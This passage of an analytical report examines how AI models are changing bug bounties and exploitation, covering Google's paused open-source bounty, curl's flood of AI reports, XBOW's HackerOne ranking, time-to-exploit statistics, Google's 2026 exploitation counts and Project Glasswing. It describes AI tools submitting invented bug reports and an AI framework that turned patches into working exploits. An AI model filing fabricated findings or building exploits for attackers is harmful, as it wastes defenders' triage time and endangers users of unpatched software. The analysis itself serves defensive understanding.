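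Wang, Banchio and colleagues conclude that higher rewards attracted more high-value flaws. This holds for important targets and very good reports, but is much less clear for severe flaws, where the elasticity was hardly higher than for flaws in general.

The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Existing participants also found more of the Tier 0 flaws. The data do not show what these people would otherwise have been doing. If some of them had left other companies' programmes, part of Google's gain was work that those companies would otherwise have received.

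The evidence that the rewards caused the increase is mixed. A statistical test for a jump in July 2024 estimated ten extra flaws a month, with an interval from eight fewer to 28 more. The same test found a significant jump for Tier 0 flaws. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products that October, and the publicity may have brought in reports. Cloud flaws made up about 40% of the main programme's total before the split. When the researchers left them out, the overall increase disappeared, though Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports still rose. Six months is also a short period for judging the rewards' effect, because flaws can take months to find.

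For comparison, the study includes two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. Their average payment still rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, so the mix of flaws must have changed. With only about 16 flaws a month, a few large awards could have caused the rise. A higher average bounty is therefore poor evidence that programmes are paying more for the same kind of flaw.

BountyBench's totals depend on what defenders choose to pay. After the July 2024 change, an agent could have earned up to $101,010 for the same serious flaw that would have earned it up to $31,337 in June.

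### The October 2026 pause

Google has now partly closed one of those two comparison programmes. That programme began in August 2022 and covers the open-source software that Google releases, including the programming language Go. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports rewards of $100 to $31,337.

Since 1 October 2026 the programme has not accepted new reports of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself. Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions and said that "the vast majority" were invalid. It had already complained in March about invented and trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Google's statement contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether valid reports had also increased or how many valid reports Google will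 now miss.

Some headlines overstate the pause. Google will still process reports that arrived before October and still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as weaknesses in how a project builds and distributes its code. Its cloud programme may accept some of the excluded flaws (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google also directs researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements rather than reports. Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027, not a reopening, though Poireault describes the bounty programme as suspended until that year.

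The rules page no longer lists a reward for a product vulnerability in any of the programme's four classes of project. A flaw in Go that would have qualified in September now has no listed price, though it is just as dangerous. Anyone using the programme's rewards to score AI models would have lost that measure just when AI submissions were rising fastest.

### curl without a bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and many other products contain it. The project ended its bounty at the start of February 2026, after a year of worthless AI-written reports. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts software projects. That move was a mistake, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, but without any reward money.

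In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that reports to the project were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Almost all showed signs of AI use, but the worthless ones had largely disappeared. Between 15% and 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project.

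Curl ended its bounty just as better models were becoming available, and both changes may have helped remove the junk reports. Stenberg, replying to a reader, said that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved. Maintainers of many other projects, including some that had not made a similar rule change, told him they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation. The curl case shows that people will send large numbers of good reports without payment, so bounties do not measure all the useful work that models do.

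Google's complaint in October and Stenberg's praise in April may also be less contradictory than they sound. Most of curl's reports (84%) are not vulnerabilities. In one April week, described in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg still considered the quality high, because the rejected reports tended to describe real bugs or unclear documentation. A company that pays for vulnerabilities might well call the same six reports invalid. Google's mention of invented bugs suggests that some of its submissions were worse than curl's, but the difference is hard to judge without Google's numbers.

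### Do barriers to reporting help the software maker?

Most programmes have responded by making reports harder to submit. GitHub introduced stricter rules for its bounty in May 2026, including a requirement that every report contain a working demonstration of the flaw, and by July it had split the bounty into public and private schemes, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). The platform Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn a payment. Cantina takes a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, now permanently bans people who submit reports in bulk.

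These examples come from *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), which presents an economic model of how such barriers affect the company that owns the software. It extends an earlier model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. If a researcher finds a flaw first, the company pays a bounty and fixes it, but if an attacker does, the company suffers a breach.

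Oyama and colleagues add two costs. The first is friction, the effort or money that a platform's rules demand from each researcher. Researchers join until the expected gain from taking part only just covers the friction, so more friction means fewer researchers. Attackers never use the platform and pay nothing. The second is triage, the company's work in checking reports. The company's expected cost is then:

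cost = K × (m × A × D + n × R × p) + b × n × e

K is the chance that the software is released with a severe flaw. Each of the m attackers has a chance A of finding the flaw first and causing damage D, and each of the n researchers has a chance R of finding it first and earning the bounty p. Each researcher puts in search effort e, and b is the triage burden per unit of effort.

When friction rises, the number of expert researchers, n, falls. The company pays fewer bounties and checks fewer reports, but attackers beat researchers to more bugs. In the main example, n drops from about 26 to nine. If triage costs nothing, the company's total cost rises by about 9%. If the triage burden b is above roughly 0.21, the saving outweighs the extra damage. This break-even point is higher for companies that would lose more in a breach, so barriers are more likely to harm them.

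This result assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that can freely adjust its bounty gains nothing from the platform's barriers, because it could discourage researchers itself by paying less. In the model, a platform might overlook the harm because each remaining researcher has fewer rivals and wins more often, even though attackers find more of the flaws first.

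The break-even figure is not a dollar amount, and nobody can look up whether Google is above or below it. Oyama and colleagues chose example values instead of estimating them from data. They assumed a generous gain for attackers, and smaller values move the break-even point to between 0.03 and 0.20, which strengthens the case for barriers. They also cite evidence that researchers and attackers often look for different flaws. If so, losing a researcher helps attackers less than the model implies.

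More basically, the model contains no worthless reports. It assumes that reports increase with genuine search effort, but the barriers exist to stop people who have made hardly any, so it leaves out the main benefit that Google and the platforms want. The model is more useful for showing that barriers can also deter skilled people than for judging the pause. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removed only bad reports would be better than any general barrier, but such a filter is hard to build. They cite a case in which reviewers dismissed reports of leaked private keys because proving the danger would have required an actual attack.

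### XBOW at the top of HackerOne

XBOW, a start-up that builds an AI system for attacking web applications, has made the best-known attempt to test AI through bounties. Its system reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025, and in August XBOW (2025) announced that it ranked first worldwide. The company chose HackerOne because it offered thousands of real, well-defended targets. This was a better test than a benchmark of old vulnerabilities in two ways: the system could not have memorised the answers, and human hunters had already had a chance to find the easy flaws.

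The ranking is based on reputation, not earnings. According to The Donut (2025), it counts the flaws a hacker has reported and gives more weight to important ones. It therefore rewards volume as well as skill. XBOW submitted about 1,060 reports in 90 days, and a person who found five exceptional exploits in that time might rank far below XBOW.

XBOW has published what happened to the reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
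|---|---|
| Resolved by the organisation | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, but not treated as a vulnerability to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Organisations had accepted 433 reports, about 41% of those submitted and about half of those with a verdict. Both shares are far higher than curl's 15–16%, though a much-studied program like curl is probably a harder target than many web applications. The 208 duplicates probably include many real flaws, so they are evidence of skill, but they gave the organisations no new information.

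The Donut reports that 54 of the submissions were critical and 242 high, so more than 70% were less severe or had no rating. Most of the 303 accepted but unresolved reports went to programmes that invite reports without offering bounties, so many valid finds probably earned nothing and would not show up in a bounty total.

XBOW's leaderboard result measures a whole system, including human review and conventional software, rather than a language model alone. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor there who leads XBOW's work, advising people not to trust a language model's claim that a flaw exists. His system confirms each flaw with conventional software. That checking may explain much of the difference between XBOW and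 the people who flooded curl and Google with invented bugs. The system dates from 2025, and current models are much stronger.

HackerOne said in *Hacking in the Age of AI* that its updated leaderboard would continue to emphasise two quality scores, one for how often a hacker's reports prove valid and one for how serious they are. Because both scores are averages, they are harder to raise just by submitting more reports, but they do not measure how difficult the flaws were to find.

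### Six hours with two free models

In November 2026 Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a new vulnerability in six hours (*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. A third party confirmed it within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, also helped Otto choose where to look for bugs. It recommended software popular enough to matter but less thoroughly studied than an operating system such as Linux. Choosing a promising target is part of a bug hunter's skill, but most benchmarks don't test it because they supply the target.

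The confirmation and the CVE show that the find was valid and new, but not how dangerous it was. The flaw is a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making unintended changes. WPIDE lets administrators run code on the web server, so an attack could seriously harm a site, but the attacker would have to target an administrator who was logged in at the time. Otto doubted that the flaw would lead to a major incident.

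The experiment suggests uplift, but it had only one participant and nobody working without AI for comparison, and a reporter who found nothing would have had less reason to publish. Otto also covers cybersecurity, so he knew how disclosure works even though he could not write code. Still, the result fits UK AISI's finding that agents could solve its hacking challenges without expert instructions. It also helps explain the pressure on bounty programmes, since thousands of people could do the same and many would check their results less carefully.

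An award for a specific, verified effect would be stronger evidence of offensive ability than a place on a leaderboard. Apple has built Target Flags into its operating systems. A researcher who captures one proves a particular degree of control, such as running code, and the flag determines the reward. The flags resemble the levels in ExploitBench, but the target is Apple's latest software and the flaw has to be new to Apple. If a model captured a flag with little human help, that would show what the model could do, and the payment would mainly indicate how much Apple thought it mattered.

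### What falling awards would mean

*HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) reported in May that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, had cut its payments for critical flaws by more than 75%. The cut could mean that AI models have made critical flaws cheap to find, but there are at least two other explanations.

If models are finding more real flaws, a programme with a fixed budget has to pay less for each, so valid reports should rise as awards fall. According to HackerOne's figures, valid reports across its platform rose by about 9% in the latest year, and the backlog of valid but unresolved reports grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though organisations were fixing flaws faster. But total payments rose by about 10%, so the average payment per valid report barely changed. The cut at the Internet Bug Bounty therefore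 does not seem to be part of a general fall in prices.

Demand for outsiders' bug reports could fall instead. A software maker that runs good models on its own code may find most flaws before outsiders do, and then has less reason to pay them. AI would have caused the drop in awards, but through the maker's use of models, so the drop would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with one. Software already searched this way might even be harder to attack.

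The third possibility is that programmes run out of people to check reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that programmes such as curl's have closed because human reviewers can handle only so many reports, whatever the price. Security managers surveyed by HackerOne said that validating one critical finding takes an average of 30 hours. A programme that is short of reviewers may cut awards or close even if models are finding few new flaws, because it has to check the false reports too. Google's explanation for its pause and curl's for ending its bounty both fit this account.

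Awards can also rise while AI models improve. Apple doubled its top award partly because its new defences had made working exploits harder to build, and it wanted researchers to keep trying.

Lower awards would also change who submits reports. If the relationship that Wang, Banchio and colleagues found in 2024 also held for cuts, reducing average payments by 75% would lower the number of flaws reported by only about 15%, but the number of exceptional reports would fall much more steeply. People whose AI agents can produce a report for almost nothing might submit nearly as many as before. A programme that cut awards to discourage invalid reports could therefore lose its best researchers first.

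## Google's 2026 exploitation data and the time-to-exploit record

Exploitation records are a more direct way than prices or bounties to check whether rising test scores have led to more attacks. In September 2026, Google reported figures that work out to about two-thirds more exploited flaws per month than in 2025. An older and more widely quoted measure, the average time to exploit, had already fallen from 63 days to below zero, partly because analysts changed which flaws they counted.

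### How analysts calculate time to exploit

Calculating an average time to exploit requires a start date, an end date, a set of flaws and an averaging method. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm, counts from the day a patch becomes available, while other analysts count from the day the flaw is disclosed. *Think Fast*, by Mandiant's Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), reports that 59% of flaws got a patch on the day of disclosure, but one Windows flaw disclosed in December 2018 had none until May 2019. If attackers had first used that flaw in March 2019, its time to exploit would have been about three months counted from disclosure, but about minus two months from the patch.

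Time-to-exploit should be measured up to the first attack, but usually nobody knows when that was. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, examined the public evidence for 3,756 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest available date was the day a catalogue of exploited flaws added an entry. Only 875 had a first-hand observation, nearly all from decoy machines that record attacks. Catalogues also add old flaws in bulk. The one run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed 287 on its first day in November 2021. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code.

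The set contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used. A shorter average time to exploit therefore does not mean that attackers reach the typical flaw sooner, since they never use most flaws.

Means and medians can also differ greatly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study in which exploit code became public after a median of 2 days and a mean of 91. The security company Rapid7 calculated a median time to exploitation of one day for its 2022 set of flaws, according to TechTarget. Mandiant's mean for flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022 was 32 days. The two companies used different data, but a few very late attacks would be enough to produce such a gap between mean and median.

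Zero-days make the average time-to-exploit negative, and attackers exploit some of them long before disclosure. An older study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. One interval of −312 days lowers the average of a hundred flaws by about three days.

### A falling average without faster attackers

Suppose attackers always use zero-days 10 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it. In the first year, investigators know of four zero-days and six n-days. In the second year they get better at noticing secret attacks and find 14 zero-days, ten of which they would have missed the year before.

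| | Zero-days (−10 days each) | N-days (+30 days each) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 6 | 14 days | 30 days |
| Second year | 14 | 6 | 2 days | −10 days |

The mean falls by 12 days and the median by 40, although every attacker worked at the same speed in both years. With more than 18 zero-days, the mean would be negative too. Slower patching has a similar effect. If software makers took ten days longer to fix each zero-day, each interval would fall from −10 to −20 days even if the attacks began on the same date.

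### Mandiant's series

Mandiant has published average times to exploit since 2018. The first two averages are in *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary of its work, and the rest are in two articles from the news site Help Net Security, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
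| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The rule for including flaws changed between analyses. Metrick and colleagues analysed 60 flaws that attackers had exploited, or that had received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. The set included flaws from 2010 and 2012 that were first seen in attacks in 2019, years after they were patched. A single eight-year gap adds about 49 days to an average over 60 flaws, so if the 63-day average includes such cases, two of them could account for all of it. The later sets contain only flaws disclosed in the years under study, which rules out gaps that long.

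The 2023 figure also leaves out 15 outliers, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. With them, the average would be 47 days, longer than the 32 days for 2021–2022. Unless Mandiant trimmed the earlier years in the same way, the steepest drop in the series may be due in large part to their exclusion.

The share of zero-days among the flaws also grew, from 58% in 2018–2019 to 62% in 2021–2022 and 70% in 2023, but this cannot explain the whole fall in the average time to exploit. For the rise from 62% to 70% alone to cut the average from 32 days to 5, attackers would have had to use n-days about 240 days after the patch and zero-days about 100 days before it. Mandiant found that attackers had used nearly all of the 2023 n-days within six months.

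Mandiant's first-week figures show no sign that attackers have become faster at exploiting n-days, although Mandiant believes they have. In 2018–2019, attackers exploited 12% of all the flaws, or about 29% of the n-days, within a week of the patch. The n-day figure was also 29% in 2023. The samples are small, at about 25 and 41 n-days, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. Still, much of the fall in the average time-to-exploit seems to come from the disappearance of very long gaps and the growing share of zero-days.

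In *M-Trends 2026*, the head of Mandiant's consulting business interprets the time-to-exploit of −7 days to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists (Kutscher, 2026). That is true of the three flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025, which were all zero-days. Public catalogues show nearly the opposite. After setting aside bulk listings, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy identified 366 flaws whose records showed whether the patch or the exploitation came first. The patch came first for 307 of them, by a median of 188 days. Most of the exploitation dates were catalogue listings, which can come long after the first attack, so Mandiant's dates are probably closer to the truth.

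The fall in time-to-exploit, whatever its exact size, is weak evidence about AI. The average had already fallen to five days for flaws disclosed in 2023, and no model completed one of UK AISI's expert hacking tasks before April 2025. Mandiant had a commercial incentive to emphasise AI's role, yet it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### 44 days, ten hours and 22 seconds

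Some accounts of *M-Trends 2026* give different numbers. Claw Times, a news site, says the report found that attackers develop exploits in 44 days, but in Mandiant's series 44 days is the average for 2020 to early 2021.

Another site, algeriatech.news, gives a mean time to exploit of 44 days for 2025, down from over 700 days five years earlier, and also quotes Mandiant's figure of −7 days. The fall from 700 to 44 must come from other data, because Mandiant's average five years earlier was 44 days. The fall resembles the one in the Zero Day Clock, a chart that *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes. The chart groups flaws by the year their CVE entries appeared and mostly dates exploitation from when exploit code appeared, which may be before or after any attack.

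Grouping flaws by year of publication makes exploitation look faster in recent years, because some of the slower exploits have not happened yet. A flaw published in 2020 but first exploited in 2025 adds a five-year interval to the 2020 data. *Certifying Ghosts* uses data taken on 1 July 2026, when a flaw published that January could have an interval of at most six months. The paper fits a curve to the medians that reaches one day in 2026 and one hour in 2030, but part of the trend may disappear as late exploits are added to the data.

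A figure of ten hours also circulates, but it does not appear in Kutscher's announcement. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which then steals data or demands a ransom. The announcement reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This interval begins after the attacker has entered the network, so it does not measure how soon attackers use a new flaw. As a time to exploit, ten hours would be much closer to the Zero Day Clock's recent medians than to any figure in Mandiant's series.

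### Google's count for 2026

A count of exploited flaws avoids some of these problems, because it needs no exact dates. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, an increase of 113%. In those eight months, 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, as reported by Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, adds figures for zero-days and for flaws that Google rates High Risk. Converted to monthly averages, they look like this:

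| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | up 67% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | up 38% |
| N-days (the remainder) | about 2.6 | about 6.6 | about 2.5 times |
| Rated High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4 times |

Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, says exploitation grew by almost 100%. The averages in her article, 10.5 a month and 18 a month, give an increase of 71%, and the unrounded totals give 67%. The only increase close to 100% is in disclosures, and it compares August with January rather than one year's average with another's.

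However, the true growth could be higher than 67%. A flaw disclosed in early 2025 could be attacked months later and still count towards that year's total, while one disclosed in August 2026 had at most a few weeks to be attacked and counted. Old attacks also keep coming to light, and Google warned in its review of 2025 zero-days that its numbers may change for this reason.

The increase looks more significant beside Mandiant's earlier counts. Mandiant counted 246 exploited flaws among those disclosed in 2021 and 2022, or 123 a year, and 138 among those disclosed in 2023, while Google counted 127 for 2025. The annual count barely changed over those years, even as the average time to exploit fell from 32 days to −7. If 2026 continues at the rate of its first eight months, it will end with about 212. The counting rules may not have stayed exactly the same, but a jump this large after several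 flat years is better evidence of a change than the long decline in the average.

Google concludes that rapid use of known, high-risk flaws is driving the increase, not a flood of new zero-days. The monthly averages partly support this. N-days account for roughly four of the seven additional flaws per month and zero-days for the other three. Zero-days still make up more than 60% of the total. Their average depends heavily on August, when there were 22, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). There were only nine or ten a month in the previous seven months.

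Zero-days' share of exploited flaws has fallen from about three-quarters in 2025. If attackers used the new n-days a week or two after the patch, the average time to exploit would rise, and a reader following only that average would think attackers had slowed down in the year they began exploiting far more flaws.

Flaws rated High Risk account for the whole increase. Attackers exploited 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. Attackers may have concentrated on the flaws most useful to them. Some of the fourfold rise may also come from analysts becoming readier to rate exploited flaws High Risk. Google's definition includes how reliably and on what scale attackers can exploit a flaw, and analysts can judge both more easily after an attack.

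None of these counts measures how many organisations were attacked. Rapid7 (2026) says attacks in 2025 relied on familiar kinds of weakness instead of zero-days, while most of the exploited flaws in Google's count for that year were zero-days. Both can be right, because Google counts each flaw once, however many victims were attacked through it. Edge devices, whose exploits fetch low prices from brokers, accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws in 2026, but their share of the victims could be much larger or smaller.

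### Flaws that AI found

Google also compared flaws that AI had probably discovered with the rest. Half of the AI-discovered flaws led to remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group with a higher rating, so AI-discovered flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

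Google attributes much of the difference to the people using the tools, who direct AI agents at important infrastructure and security boundaries. The comparison also doesn't cover all AI discoveries, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Researchers are probably also more likely to publicise AI's role when a find is impressive, which would make the labelled flaws look more serious than the unlabelled ones.

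In early 2026 an autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access and remote-support products, which let technicians control other people's computers from a distance. An attacker could use the flaw without logging in. One group was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. They stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

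Four days is fast, but Metrick and colleagues recorded two flaws from 2018 that attackers had used within hours of the patch. The spread to six groups in a week is more worrying, and a time-to-exploit average would not show it, because that average measures only the time to the first attack.

Google has not said that any of the six groups used AI. The case shows that a defender's AI can help attackers by revealing a flaw that some owners do not patch in time. If the agent had not found the flaw, it might have stayed hidden for years, or attackers might have found it and used it before a patch existed. Google describes the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

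### AI in attackers' hands

Direct evidence that attackers use AI to make exploits is recent. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed AI had helped develop a zero-day exploit held by an attacker. A criminal group planned to use the exploit on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch, and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

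SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the first confirmed case. Google expressed high confidence that a model was used, based on signs in the code such as a severity score that the model had invented. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The group's mistakes probably interfered with its use of the exploit. The exploit also bypassed two-factor authentication, which usually helps only someone who already has the password. The case therefore shows that criminals could obtain a zero-day exploit with AI's help, but not that they could do much damage with it.

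The November 2026 findings bear more directly on the rise in n-days. Google's investigators described an AI framework that analysed security patches and turned them into exploits. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that no human was in the loop. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the framework also launched the exploits. A patch reveals where the flaw was by showing what the software's maker changed. Turning that information into an exploit used to take a specialist, and owners who were slow to update benefited from the delay.

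This is much the same task that ExploitBench sets, making it the clearest match so far between what the benchmarks test and what attackers do. However, one framework cannot show how many of the 141 exploited flaws involved AI. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) also used the report to promote the company's own AI defence products, which is a reason to want figures as well as examples.

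### Four explanations for the increase

If attackers exploit a constant share of all flaws, more disclosures will mean more exploited flaws even if nothing about the attackers has changed. Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. To compare this with 2025, we have to estimate that year's disclosures. If they ran at the January 2026 level all year, the share was 0.21%. Greig reports that submissions to the US vulnerability database were a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. If the January 2026 level of disclosures was likewise a third above the level throughout 2025, the share was 0.28%. The 2026 figure lies between the two, so on this rough estimate growth in disclosures could account for the whole increase in exploited flaws.

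But the extra flaws are probably not typical. Many came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router-maker Totolink. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of the companies that received Claude Mythos Preview early, also counts against a constant share. It found that the companies' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, while the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, mostly because the number of exploited flaws stayed the same while the total grew. The unchanged number is more informative, and suggests that attackers gain little when a large software maker finds and fixes its own flaws. However, before the launch, only about 1.4% of these companies' flaws had been exploited within a month, so a modest increase would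 have been hard to detect.

Better detection could also raise the count. It would probably add most to the zero-days, since an attack through an unknown flaw is harder to notice than one through a flaw defenders already know to look for. But in Google's figures, n-days grew faster. Detection is a more plausible explanation for August's 22 zero-days, and it may explain part of the earlier growth in Mandiant's zero-day share, as Mandiant's analysts suggested.

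Changes in reporting are the hardest explanation to rule out. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 19 days on which a single catalogue listed 25 or more exploited flaws, and a researcher who treated those as the dates of the attacks would wrongly infer a wave of them. Google's threat analysts combine their own investigations with other sources, so their total could rise if more organisations published what they saw. But such a change would not obviously leave the monthly rate exactly the same in every category except High Risk, unless the ratings had changed too.

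Attackers' use of AI best explains the pattern in Google's data. AI would be expected to speed up work on known flaws (n-days) first, because the patch supplies most of the information a model needs, and n-days did grow fastest. Google presents this explanation only as a possibility, whereas Greig's headline is that AI "fuels exploitation". The November framework makes the possibility more credible. AI probably contributed to the rise in 2026, but no published figure separates its effect from that of the extra disclosures.

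In 2023, attackers used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment add-on the day after exploit code became public. A flaw in Fortinet's network equipment, with an almost equally high severity score, took them nearly three months because a working attack had to get past several protections. If AI models are removing that difficulty, the gap in time to exploit between easy and hard flaws should be shrinking. *Certifying Ghosts* finds that the median time to exploit no longer varies much with severity, but severity scores measure how bad an attack would be more than how hard it is to build.

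Attacks have grown much more slowly than test scores. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete rose more than fourfold between the middle of 2025 and the middle of Google's 2026 period, while the number of exploited flaws per month rose by two-thirds. Exploited High Risk flaws rose fourfold, but one match between two growth rates doesn't justify converting one into the other. Exploits were the starting point for only 32% of intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and a model that made every exploit free would not directly affect the rest.

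## Project Glasswing and curl: what models found in working software

Google's counts show which flaws attackers used, but not what it took to find them. The largest public record of a model searching for flaws in working software comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. The model can't have memorised these flaws, as it might have memorised those in a benchmark. However, most of the figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who seldom report how much searching each result took.

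### Who took part and how the search worked

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a wider programme that also covers its newer models.

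Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software, using a method described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and reported either a flaw with a demonstration or no flaw. A final agent filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

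Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

### More flaws, but also more searching

Epoch AI looked for an effect in public records by comparing the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations in the programme with the 2025 baseline. The count was 142% above the baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to grow, because a flaw can take some time to reach the public catalogue.

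The timing suggests that Glasswing caused the rise, but not that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models. Suppose a company used to find ten serious flaws a month and now finds 36. The new model might find 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar. Or the company might have spent 3.6 times as much on searching, which would give the same result with the old model if the extra searching was equally productive. It could also have doubled its spending and found 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar.

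Spending very likely rose a lot, because the credits made searching free for the partners. OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more money. Nobody has published how much each company searched before and after April, so we cannot use the CVE count to separate the two causes. The count also does not measure harm. Mosk found that attackers did not exploit more of the early recipients' flaws after those recipients got the model.

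A fairer comparison has each model do the same amount of searching on the same code. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on five levels of severity. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two. It reached the highest level, full control of what the program does next, on ten targets.

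This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model, though an equal number of runs does not mean equal spending. Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-finding, writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Mythos Preview costs several times as much as Opus 4.6. If a Mythos Preview run cost more than about 2.3 times as much as an Opus 4.6 run, the older model may have found more minor crashes per dollar. Price would not explain Mythos Preview's ten cases of full control, because Opus 4.6 had none.

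### Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and AWS

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most useful partner figures. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI's summary, Mozilla's view is that Mythos Preview matched elite security researchers but found no new classes of flaw.

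*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, reports that Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in April. That was more than in the previous 15 months together, so the earlier average was below 28.2 a month. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the April fixes, and the remaining 152 are still more than five times that average. Some of these 152 fixes may have followed up the model's findings, but Mozilla must also have been putting more work into security or using other tools.

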